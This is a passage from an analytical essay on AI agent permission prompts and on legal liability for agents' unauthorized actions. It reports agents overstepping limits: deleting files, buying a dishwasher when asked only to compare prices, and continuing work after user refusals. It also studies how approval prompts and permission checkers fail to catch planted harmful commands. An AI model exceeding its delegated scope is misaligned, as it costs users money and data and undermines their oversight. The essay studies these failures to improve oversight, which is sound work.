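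Having a person review whatever the checker allows wouldn't have helped much either, since testers blocked only six of the 116 planted commands it let through.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It used a model to rate how much harm each session contained and whether the user had explicitly asked for it. By these ratings, 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the checker contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those doing riskier work may have preferred to approve each step themselves.

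Volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study of approval screens did much better than Anthropic's testers, refusing 45% of harmful requests even with the most basic prompt. But the volunteers had nothing else to do, and half of the requests they judged were harmful. Anthropic's testers were trying to get through a coding session in which nearly every prompt was routine. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to be the main danger when harmful requests are rare, so their better screens might also help less in daily use.

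*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) provides similar evidence from real work. It followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents, across 11,429 reviews. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. In the same projects, approval of code written by people fell over the same period. The reviewers may have learned that the agents' code was usually good, which would justify some of the extra approvals. The study also concerns approval of finished code, which a reviewer can reject before it does any harm, rather than permission to act.

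Sometimes the prompt gives even an attentive user too little information to make a real decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents damaging users' files. In 80 of them, users had switched on automatic approval, often because the alternative was answering hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains, which the prompt doesn't show.

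### Commands, plans and choices

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. These percentages alone aren't enough to conclude that users think about plans but approve prompts without thinking. If 3% of commands deserved refusal, a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% of them. And a user may reject a good plan just to ask for a different software library.

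The planted commands are better evidence about prompts, because we know users should have refused each one. An equivalent test for plans would insert a bad step and count how many users noticed it. Without such a test, the 39% shows that users are willing to say no, but not that they can find a dangerous step in a plan.

Still, users probably make better decisions about a plan than about a bare command, because they see the plan once, in ordinary language, and can change it before the agent starts work. But a user who corrects a plan at nine o'clock hasn't decided how the agent should handle a login error at ten. When a re-consent trigger occurs, the agent could present a short revised plan, such as "The login failed. I can ask your colleague for access or finish the rest without it." I expect users would consider that more carefully than a bare command, although these figures don't test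 it.

Programmers report paying more attention to some requests than to others. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions:

| How respondents handle permission requests | Share |
|---|---|
| Read them carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Approve them by default | 20.6% |
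| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Check requests to write, delete or gain privileges more closely | 76.6% |
| Check unexpected requests more closely | 63.6% |

If the respondents' answers are accurate, users will probably give more thought to a few questions about deletions and new access than to a question about every command. But people may overestimate how careful they are. Anthropic's testers mostly approved clearly dangerous commands, the kind respondents said they check.

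*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often. They may be watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong, instead of approving each step in advance. That can suit a long repair to a set of tests, but it is much less useful for deleting a branch, which is over before the user can react.

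Whether the user makes a real decision also depends on the kind of question. *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when AI agents should ask before acting, separates asking for permission from asking for a missing fact. A user can say yes by reflex to a request for permission, such as "May I permanently delete this file?", but has to make a choice to answer a factual question like "Which of the two files named final_report.pdf do you mean?" If there are four old branches, "Which one?" is a better question than "May I delete this one?" A hurried user could still choose the first on the list, but would at least have seen that there were others.

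### Rules that send the question back

Users could avoid repeated prompts by deciding in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this in August 2026 with 113 people in the United States who had no software background. Each supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of sorting email, getting to the airport and finishing travel plans. The assistant proposed 11 actions that the tasks required and seven that went beyond them, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

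One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a model reviewed the actions and passed the doubtful ones to the participant. The third group began by writing standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information.

The 35 people in the third group wrote 140 rules, of which 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Most rules therefore postponed the decision until the assistant was about to act, and participants then tended to say yes. Of the 148 out-of-scope actions that ran in this group, 133 ran because the participant approved them at the prompt.

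| | Approved every action | Automatic review | Own standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Out-of-scope actions approved when shown | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time spent on rules and prompts | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After adjustment, people with standing rules blocked out-of-scope actions at a rate 20.1 percentage points lower than people who approved each action individually. The gap between standing rules and automatic review was 14.5 points, but was no longer statistically significant once Yan corrected for the number of comparisons. Yan had added participants to the rules group after the first round of recruitment, but the results were similar without them.

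The reviewing model passed all seven out-of-scope actions to the participants, so people made the final decision in that group too, and the study doesn't compare people with a checker that can block actions on its own. We also can't tell why the rule-writers approved more. Those who wrote "never" for a category got no prompts about it, so the people who did get prompts may have been more willing to agree in the first place. This can't be the whole explanation, because more out-of-scope actions ran in this group even when we count everything that "never" blocked. Perhaps writing rules made participants feel that the assistant was already under control. Participants reported a strong sense of control with all three designs, so we can infer little from that feeling about how much a design blocks.

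"Ask" was a reasonable choice for most participants. A rule against spending any money would have blocked the ride to the airport, and a rule allowing it would have let the assistant buy the lounge pass. None of the day's tasks required reading private information, so answering "never" for that category wouldn't have blocked any of them. Participants couldn't know this when they wrote the rule, so 23 of the 35 chose "ask". A narrower rule such as "pay for transport up to $40" might have settled more in advance, but the study offered only the four broad categories.

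The day was also a simulation that lasted about 11 minutes and involved no real money or messages. People might guard their actual bank records more carefully. They might also get more tired of answering over months of use.

### Whether a step approved at the prompt is still out of scope

Before anyone took part, Yan decided which actions went beyond the tasks, and an action kept that label even if the participant approved it. This is a sensible way to compare designs, but it doesn't show that the assistant acted without authorization when it bought travel insurance after the participant had clicked "allow".

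If an AI agent accurately describes a step that the first approval didn't cover, and the user understands it and agrees before it runs, the step is then within scope. Even the narrow view accepts this. Yan likewise notes that these approvals didn't break the participants' rules, because "ask" had left the decision to them.

The 133 approved actions are therefore poor evidence that the assistant disobeyed anyone, and some may not be evidence of weak protection either. One of the seven actions was calling the airport to confirm the flight. Depending on the group, 84% to 100% of the people asked about it said yes, and many of them probably wanted the call. Blocking it would have kept the assistant within the original tasks but denied those users something they wanted.

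Other approvals are more worrying because they contradicted participants' earlier answers. Before the simulated day, Yan had asked participants how they would want an assistant to handle examples of such actions. In 56 cases, a person in the rules group who had answered "never" later got a prompt about the matching action, and they approved it in 24 of them. Some may have changed their minds once they saw the details, in which case asking again worked as it should. Others may have clicked without thinking, which would make the new approval worth less than the earlier "never".

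The agent usually can't tell a careless click from a considered one. Under the test of actual authority, an agent that sees the user choose "allow" has good reason to believe that the user agrees. On Dougherty's account, evidence of consent has to be stronger when a mistake would do more harm. A company that knows most testers approved a clearly dangerous command also knows that the fiftieth click of a session is weak evidence of agreement. I think a click is enough for an ordinary step that the prompt described accurately. Before deleting a shared branch, the agent should get better evidence, for instance by having the user type the branch's name.

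A user's approval isn't a real decision if the prompt leaves out the fact that matters. A user who approves sending report.csv to the auditor without knowing that it contains raw invoice rows hasn't lifted the restriction to sending only summary totals. Similarly, a practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues described approving what they thought a prompt meant and then seeing the agent do something else.

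The scope of a refusal is often unclear too. In another of Salerno and colleagues' examples, a practitioner debugging with Codex refused several of its requests. After a while the agent stopped asking but kept working, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. Someone who won't let an agent read a password file may object only to opening that file, or to any solution that needs the password, and clicking "deny" doesn't show which. The agent should treat the refusal as covering any alternative that would have the effect the user probably objected to, and ask if it isn't sure.

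Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference. A programmer who allows 20 installations in an afternoon may trust the agent or may be rushing to meet a deadline. If the software learns from those clicks and stops asking, it will treat approvals given in a hurry as permanent permission.

### When a question is worth asking

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the user's attention. It is my own illustration and doesn't come from any of these studies. Asking pays if

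(1 − *p*) × *q* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the user would agree to the step if they considered it properly, *q* is the chance that they notice a bad step when asked, *L* is the loss if a bad step goes ahead, and *c* is the cost of the interruption.

Suppose an AI agent is about to delete some data. There is a 90% chance that the user would agree, a wrong deletion would cost $500, and an interruption costs $3. If the user notices a bad step 17% of the time, like the testers early in a session, asking is worth 0.1 × 0.17 × $500 = $8.50, so the agent should ask. If the user notices only 5% of the time, like the testers after 50 prompts, asking is worth $2.50 and the agent shouldn't ask, even though the deletion is just as risky. The interruption is worthwhile only if the user notices more than 6% of bad steps.

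If a wrong deletion would cost $5,000, the question is worth $25 even to the tired user. This may be why Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, despite its testers' results. If a backup limits the loss to $20, the question is worth only 34 cents to the attentive user.

The formula's most serious omission is the effect of one question on the next. A needless question costs $3 and may also make the user less attentive to later ones. If 50 trivial prompts lower *q* from 17% to 5%, they reduce the value of a later question about the $500 deletion by $6, on top of costing $150 in interruptions. Ashley Zlatinov, who heads product public policy at Anthropic, compared this "consent fatigue" to the way people dismiss cookie banners. In remarks reported by IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, Zlatinov described an agent asking for approval every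 15 or 20 seconds, and suggested that users could choose which kinds of access they care about. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had either bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for terminal commands.

The formula also leaves out good steps that the user refuses by mistake, the delay when the user is asleep, and how an early mistake can spoil later work. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) models the timing of confirmations in tasks with many steps. Salerno and colleagues report that its 48 participants preferred confirming some intermediate steps to checking only at the end. If an agent picks the wrong conference date, the user should be able to correct it before the agent books the flight, hotel and taxi, because the loss from the error would include all three.

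The formula also doesn't compare asking the user with using a permission checker. If a checker catches 89% of bad steps, reviewing the $500 deletion is worth $44.50, far more than asking even an attentive user, but the 89% applies only to clearly dangerous commands. In Yang and colleagues' tests, where most of the rules were unstated, Claude Code's checker approved 54% of the out-of-scope actions it reviewed. A checker can't discover that Alex meant only the login component, but Alex can say so, even when tired, if the agent asks which components to include instead of just showing a delete command with an "allow" button.

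Finally, the formula counts only losses that have a price. Emily lost nothing of value when the agent deleted her promotional emails, so *L* was close to zero and the formula gave the agent no reason to ask. Zhang and colleagues would say it should have asked anyway, because the inbox was hers. The formula also doesn't account for who bears the loss. When an agent is about to delete a colleague's branch, the user bears the $3 cost of the interruption and the colleague loses the work, so a user who cares only about their own losses will turn off the questions too soon.

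## Whether being legally bound by an action means having approved it

When an AI agent takes a step that nobody approved, somebody still has to bear the cost. Suppose a user asks an agent to compare prices for dishwashers. The agent finds one for $640 in a sale that ends at midnight and buys it with the user's saved card. Like the table that Jason Yeh's assistant booked, this purchase is out of scope even on the wide view, but the user may still have to pay for it.

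The user may owe the shop money even if the request did not amount to approval of the purchase. Approval depends on what the user and the AI agent communicated to each other, but the debt also depends on what the shop could see and what the user did afterwards. In this case, the shop never saw the request and has already shipped a dishwasher.

### What the shop had reason to believe

Agency law protects people in the shop's position through apparent authority, which lets a legal agent bind a principal who led a third party to believe the legal agent was authorized. Under section 2.03 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, that belief must be reasonable and traceable to something the principal said or did. Actual authority depends instead on what the principal conveyed to the legal agent.

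Suppose a company appoints a purchasing manager and privately tells them never to spend more than $5,000. The manager orders $8,000 worth of desks from a supplier who knows the manager's title but not the limit. The company has to pay the supplier, but it can recover its loss from the manager, who broke an instruction. It couldn't do that if having to pay meant it had approved the order.

In an analysis of shopping by AI agents, the law firm FBT Gibbons calls apparent authority a subset of actual authority. That must be a slip, since the manager had apparent authority to order the desks but no actual authority. The firm also points out that a merchant may receive only an order from a platform it recognizes, with a valid login and a working card. These suggest that the account is genuine and that somebody can pay, but they don't show that the user wanted this dishwasher. Some of these signals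 also come from the platform, which weakens the shop's case because apparent authority has to rest on the principal's own conduct.

The shop's case is strongest if the user once linked the AI agent to the shop's website and ticked a box letting the agent place orders. The shop could reasonably rely on that, even if the user was thinking only of groceries at the time. If the agent worked in the user's own browser, the shop probably assumed that the user was clicking. In that case, it had no belief about any agent's authority, so the doctrine is a poor fit.

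Spending limits are also easy to misread as approval of a particular purchase. FBT Gibbons describes an office manager who asks an AI agent to reorder the usual printer toner. The agent buys a substitute from a new merchant and pays extra for overnight delivery. The order is below the spending threshold and complies with the platform's rule on substitutes, but the office manager disputes the charge. The threshold shows how much money the office was prepared to risk, and a merchant who knew about it might be entitled to rely on it. But it is very weak evidence that the office manager wanted a different brand from an unfamiliar merchant.

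### Keeping the dishwasher

The user finds the shop's confirmation email the next morning, likes the price and arranges a delivery time. This probably ratifies the purchase. Ratification is a principal's later acceptance of an act that was unauthorized at the time. Under section 4.01 of the Restatement, a principal can ratify by agreeing openly or by behaving in a way that justifies assuming consent. The purchase then has the same legal effect as if the principal had authorized it beforehand.

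Ratifying the purchase can't show that the original request covered it, because a purchase the request covered would not have needed ratifying. The user made a new decision in the morning, knowing the price and the model.

Under section 4.06, that decision doesn't bind the user if they were missing material facts and didn't realize it. If the AI agent also bought a $120 service plan that the email didn't mention, the user can still object after arranging delivery. But a user who realizes they haven't seen the full order and accepts it anyway takes the risk of a surprise. The user also can't accept the dishwasher and reject the delivery charge, because section 4.07 requires a principal to ratify the whole transaction or none of it.

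Keeping the goods can count as acceptance, depending on why the user keeps them. Having a plumber install a dishwasher is very good evidence of consent, while leaving it in the hallway for two days to arrange a return is poor evidence. Silence can also count as acceptance, depending on whether the user knew about the purchase. A user who hasn't opened the email about it has accepted nothing, but one who read the email in March and first complains in May will struggle to deny having accepted it, because a shop would reasonably expect an unhappy customer to object sooner.

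Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, advise companies that offer shopping agents to let customers review and correct each transaction before it becomes final. They argue that a customer who could have corrected an error but didn't has arguably adopted the purchase. The review screen is a good idea, but ignoring it may be weak evidence that the customer approved the purchase. Anthropic's test of permission prompts suggests that people given a chance to learn a fact don't necessarily know it.

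Ratification can also affect later tasks. If the user keeps the dishwasher without comment and next month asks for a comparison of dryers, the AI agent has some evidence that this user doesn't mind it buying things. A human assistant might reasonably draw that conclusion after three or four such purchases, and the user's conduct could then give the assistant actual authority. One purchase is weak evidence, especially if the user kept the dishwasher only because returning it was a nuisance. The user can avoid the problem by telling the agent that this purchase is fine but that it should ask next time.

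### Treating the AI agent as the user's tool

If the shop assumed that the user was clicking, its best argument is that the AI agent's click was legally the user's own act. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute enacted by 49 US states, supports this argument. It uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without a person reviewing each step, but such a program is a tool, not a legal agent.

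Under section 9, an electronic record such as an order is attributable to a person if it was that person's act. The official comment extends this to the acts of a person's electronic agent. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no human was aware of what they did. The shop's checkout system is also an electronic agent, so the dishwasher contract may have involved no human decision on either side. The user can't escape the contract merely because nobody looked at the order.

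These sections remove one objection to the contract, but they don't make every automated order binding. Under Section 9, the effect of an attributed record depends on the context and surrounding circumstances. The statute also suits simpler programs better than AI agents. When an office sets its software to reorder paper whenever fewer than ten boxes remain, every order follows from a rule somebody chose, but an agent that buys a dishwasher after being asked to compare several isn't following such a rule.

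Stern and Greenwood read section 10(2) as letting customers reverse a purchase if the AI agent gave them no way to prevent or correct an error, and they note that no contract can remove this right. The statute's wording is narrower, covering an error that an individual makes while dealing with *somebody else's* electronic agent, such as typing 100 instead of 1 on a shop's automated order page. The individual must also promptly notify the other side, take reasonable steps to return the goods and not have benefited from them.

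The dishwasher user made no error of this kind. They typed exactly what they meant, and the program acting for them got it wrong. A lawyer could argue that the AI agent belongs to the company that runs it, but that still wouldn't make the error the user's.

Another part of section 10 could help the user if they and the shop agreed on a security procedure, such as a code sent to the user's phone before each order. The user may be able to cancel if they followed the procedure, the shop skipped it, and the code would have exposed the mistake.

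Otherwise the user has to rely on the general law of mistake. It lets a customer avoid a contract over a one-sided mistake about a basic assumption if the mistake materially harms them and they didn't bear the risk of it. The other side must also have had reason to know of the mistake, or enforcing the contract must be unconscionable. Stern and Greenwood give the example of an AI agent that books a trip to Paris, France, for a customer whose conference is in Paris, Texas. The French hotel would have had reason to know of the mistake if the agent had left a note about a conference in Texas. The shop that sold the dishwasher had no such clue, since people often buy dishwashers at 11 p.m.

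It is also unclear whether users bear the risk of an AI agent's mistakes simply because everybody knows that AI agents make them. Stern and Greenwood raise this question but do not answer it, and they describe the statute's rules on errors as largely untested.

### Actions that nobody expected

Two international bodies have tried to write clearer rules. The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024, which has no force in a country until that country enacts it. Under Article 7, the parties can agree on how to attribute an automated action. If they haven't, the action is attributed to the person who used the system "for that purpose".

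The guide that UNCITRAL (2025) published with the law attributes an action to the person with the strongest link to it, based on factors such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. That person doesn't have to know about each operation, and their state of mind is irrelevant. The guide therefore gives little support to a user who objects that they were using the AI agent to compare, not to buy. Under Article 7, an unexpected outcome also does not by itself defeat attribution.

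This is less harsh than it sounds, because attribution means little here. The guide explains that Article 7 only identifies the person behind an output, so that nobody can treat the software as a party in its own right. Other rules determine the consequences, including liability. Attributing the purchase to the user therefore doesn't settle whether they owe the $640, and it doesn't address whether they approved the purchase.

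Article 8, which countries may leave out, addresses the $640 more directly. The shop can't rely on the purchase if two conditions are met:

- The user could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The shop knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user did not expect it.

An order for one dishwasher doesn't meet the second condition because it looks like any other order, but an order for 40 dishwashers to a one-bedroom apartment might. The user's protection therefore depends on how strange the order looked to the shop, even though the user's approval was the same in both cases.

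Under the first condition, Article 8 would stop protecting users if AI agents became notorious for buying things when asked only for prices, because users could then reasonably expect it. Their requests would still mean the same thing. The rule makes sense as a way of dividing risk, since people who know about a danger can guard against it. But if it also determined what users agree to, an AI agent could widen its own permission by misbehaving often enough.

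The European Law Institute (ELI), an association of lawyers that drafts model legislation, gives consumers more protection in its model rules on digital assistants, which its members adopted in April 2025 (*ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants*, 2025). *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) describes Article 22, which limits the attribution of an assistant's actions to the consumer when the assistant departs from reasonable expectations. Article 6 requires suppliers to let consumers confirm a transaction, object to it, or opt out entirely.

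Article 22 seems to cover the dishwasher purchase, since few people expect a price comparison to end in one. But if the consumer isn't bound, the shop may have to pay for an unwanted delivery. At the webinar, Sophia Tang of Wuhan University questioned whether this is fair to traders. She also doubted that the Institute, which treats assistants as tools, had really moved away from agency law. Dirk Staudenmayer of the European Commission warned that some of the rules might impose obligations so rigid that they hinder innovation.

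Businesses can settle the matter by contract. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), a working draft that the European Law Institute has not approved, offers three definitions of an "unexpected outcome". Suppose a restaurant and a kitchen supplier have a contract that lets either side use AI agents to place orders. The restaurant tells its agent to compare dishwashers, but the agent orders one.

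| An outcome is unexpected if it | Is the order unexpected? |
|---|---|
| Falls outside the uses that the contract allows | No, because the contract allows orders |
| Was not reasonable for the parties to expect, given the system and its uses under the contract | Arguable, since orders are routine between them |
| Departs from the objectives that the user set | Yes, because the restaurant wanted a comparison |

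Only the last definition depends on what the restaurant approved, since the other two depend on the relationship between the businesses. The draft also offers a choice of consequences for an unexpected order. In one version, the restaurant doesn't bear the order's effects. In another, it stays bound unless it promptly tells the supplier that it doesn't want to be. Under that version, a restaurant that forgot to send the notice would have to pay for the dishwasher, even though its delay wouldn't show what it had asked the AI agent to do.

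### What the bank counts as authorized

The user may give up on the shop and ask the bank to reverse the payment. In the United States, the answer can depend on which card the AI agent used.

Regulation E covers debit card payments and other electronic transfers from a consumer's account. A transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the consumer made it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it. But if the consumer gave somebody the card, code or other means of access, that person's transfers generally count as authorized until the consumer tells the bank that they no longer are.

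The regulation's official commentary applies this to a family member or co-worker who exceeds the authority the consumer gave. The consumer is fully liable for those transfers until the bank receives notice. Suppose a man lends his sister a debit card for groceries and she buys a television. Under the commentary, she has exceeded her authority, but he still bears the loss. "Authorized" is therefore a technical label for the bank's purposes, since the bank can't know what the siblings agreed.

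It is less clear how this applies to an AI agent, because the regulation defines a "person" as a human being or an organization. One reading is that the user made the transfer with software as a tool, so no other person was involved and the transfer wasn't unauthorized. Another is that the company behind the AI agent made it. If the user had given that company the card details, the exception for shared access would apply. The user probably bears the loss under either reading. The user has a stronger case if the company never received the card details, for instance because the shop had stored them, but the bank could then still argue for the first reading.

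Under Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, a cardholder owes at most $50 if the person who used the card had no "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and, again, the cardholder received no benefit. According to the commentary, state or other applicable law determines whether authority existed, so the dispute returns to what the user had led the shop to believe. Someone who ticked the box letting the AI agent place orders may have to pay the full $640.

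So a user who makes the same request could be liable for the whole price on a debit card but for no more than $50 on a credit card. Under any theory of consent, the scope of the user's approval would be the same with either card. The difference makes sense only if these rules divide losses among customers, shops and banks.

The user should also decide about the dishwasher before calling the bank, because having it installed would be a benefit under both regulations and evidence of ratification.

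Merchants may lose some disputes that the law would let them win. FBT Gibbons points out that merchants' fraud systems look for stolen cards and hijacked accounts. A merchant can prove that the login was genuine and the product arrived, but the user's complaint is that a legitimate AI agent went too far, which the existing procedures for reversing charges may not clearly cover. The merchant usually can't reconstruct how a request to compare became an order, because the user and the AI company hold those records.

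### Entering the shop's website

The AI agent had to enter the shop's website through the user's account before it could buy anything. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorization. In 2026, American courts had to decide whether a user's permission authorizes an AI agent to access a site when the site's owner objects.

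The case concerned Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon for a logged-in user. Amazon sent Perplexity a letter telling it to stop, then sued. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that in March Judge Maxine Chesney found strong evidence that Perplexity had broken the law by continuing after the letter, and barred its AI agents from Amazon's systems. The judge relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), which held that a company using Facebook accounts with their owners' consent also needed Facebook's permission once Facebook had objected.

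A department store can turn away a personal shopper even if it would welcome the customer who sent them. The customer can give the shopper money and a list, but not the right to walk around someone else's building. Similarly, a user can approve an AI agent's visit to a website, but whether to allow the visit is partly up to the site owner.

In August, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the ban. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that no other federal appeals court had yet ruled on AI agents under this law. The judges held that the user, not Perplexity, had probably accessed Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help. They called the assistant "a tool, not a person", according to Ravia and Hammer's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Shopping Agent* (2026).

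The ruling depended on where the software ran. On the evidence before the court, the assistant worked inside the browser on the user's own computer, and Perplexity's servers didn't communicate directly with Amazon's. The judges did not decide what would happen on different facts. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court turned down a further request from Amazon on September 10. Eleven days later, Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reported that Amazon had filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the court something inconsistent with evidence from its own servers. Amazon had also blocked Muse, an AI product from Meta, from its store.

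In *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, a commentary for the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, Wu (2026) proposes that courts ask on whose behalf an AI agent was acting. Wu thinks the location of the software is the wrong test, since many agents now run on their providers' machines. A user's right to enter a site would pass to the agent's provider, but only for the delegated task and whatever is necessary or incidental to it. Courts would presume that the agent was acting for the user unless the site owner showed that a particular visit served the provider's own ends.

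Wu answers the personal-shopper argument by distinguishing whether users may enter from how they enter. The user's login remains valid, and Amazon objects only to the software the user has chosen. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police sergeant hadn't violated the hacking law by searching a database he was entitled to use, even though he did it for a bribe. Wu compares Amazon's objection to the rule the sergeant broke. Amazon could still sue for breach of contract or close the accounts of users who break its terms, though nothing in the record suggests that it had closed any.

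This argument against treating shopping software as criminal hacking is persuasive but not conclusive because, as Wu acknowledges, *Van Buren* left open whether limits in contracts and policies can count as barriers to entry.

The proposal is hard to apply to the dishwasher purchase. If Perplexity had used the logged-in session to collect Amazon's prices for its own database, it would clearly have gone beyond the user's task. But when an AI agent buys a dishwasher by mistake, it is acting for the user, and its provider gains nothing. The user's authority shouldn't cover the purchase, because it goes beyond the delegated task, yet Amazon couldn't show that the provider was acting for its own purposes. Wu's presumption would therefore seem to protect the visit. That may be the right result under a criminal statute, since the alternative is to prosecute somebody for a misunderstanding. But it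 also means that we can infer very little from the lawfulness of a website visit about whether the user approved what the AI agent did there.

The Ninth Circuit's approach has a similar limit. If the AI agent is the user's tool, then the user has opened every page it opens, including pages the user never meant to visit. The hacking law punishes only intentional access, which should protect someone who asked for a price comparison, because a court could hardly find that the user intended to open every page the agent chose.

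### Who should pay for the mistake

There are good reasons to make the user pay the shop. The user chose the AI agent and gave it access to a logged-in account with a saved card, while the shop had no way to read the agent's instructions. A user who knows they will have to pay for a stray purchase has a reason to remove the card, set a low limit or write "don't buy anything". And if customers could cancel any order by blaming their software, someone who had changed their mind could falsely blame it too.

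But these incentives work only on users who can foresee the mistake. Someone who asks an AI agent to compare dishwasher prices has no obvious reason to add that it shouldn't buy one. The company that runs the agent is better able to prevent the mistake, because it can study many such requests and add a confirmation screen before checkout. It has less reason to do so if users bear every loss. The user would also be paying for a choice they didn't make and, in this case, had kept for themselves by asking only for information.

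These considerations point to different answers for the shop and the AI company. A shop that had no warning should usually be able to rely on the order, at least if the user had set up the account and the card. The user should then be able to recover the loss from the company if the record shows that the AI agent exceeded the request. UNCITRAL's guide allows for such a claim, since its model law doesn't affect a user's rights against the provider of the system. Many users will find that claim hard to bring, because the provider wrote the terms of service and the price of a dishwasher doesn't justify a lawsuit.

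Suppose the shop takes the dishwasher back but charges $60 to collect it. The user pays, because the shop did nothing wrong, and then asks the AI company to refund the $60. The company may reply that the user must have authorized the purchase, since the shop was entitled to payment and the bank refused to reverse the charge. But the shop and the bank were entitled to rely on the login and the card, whereas the company had the user's request, which was to compare prices.
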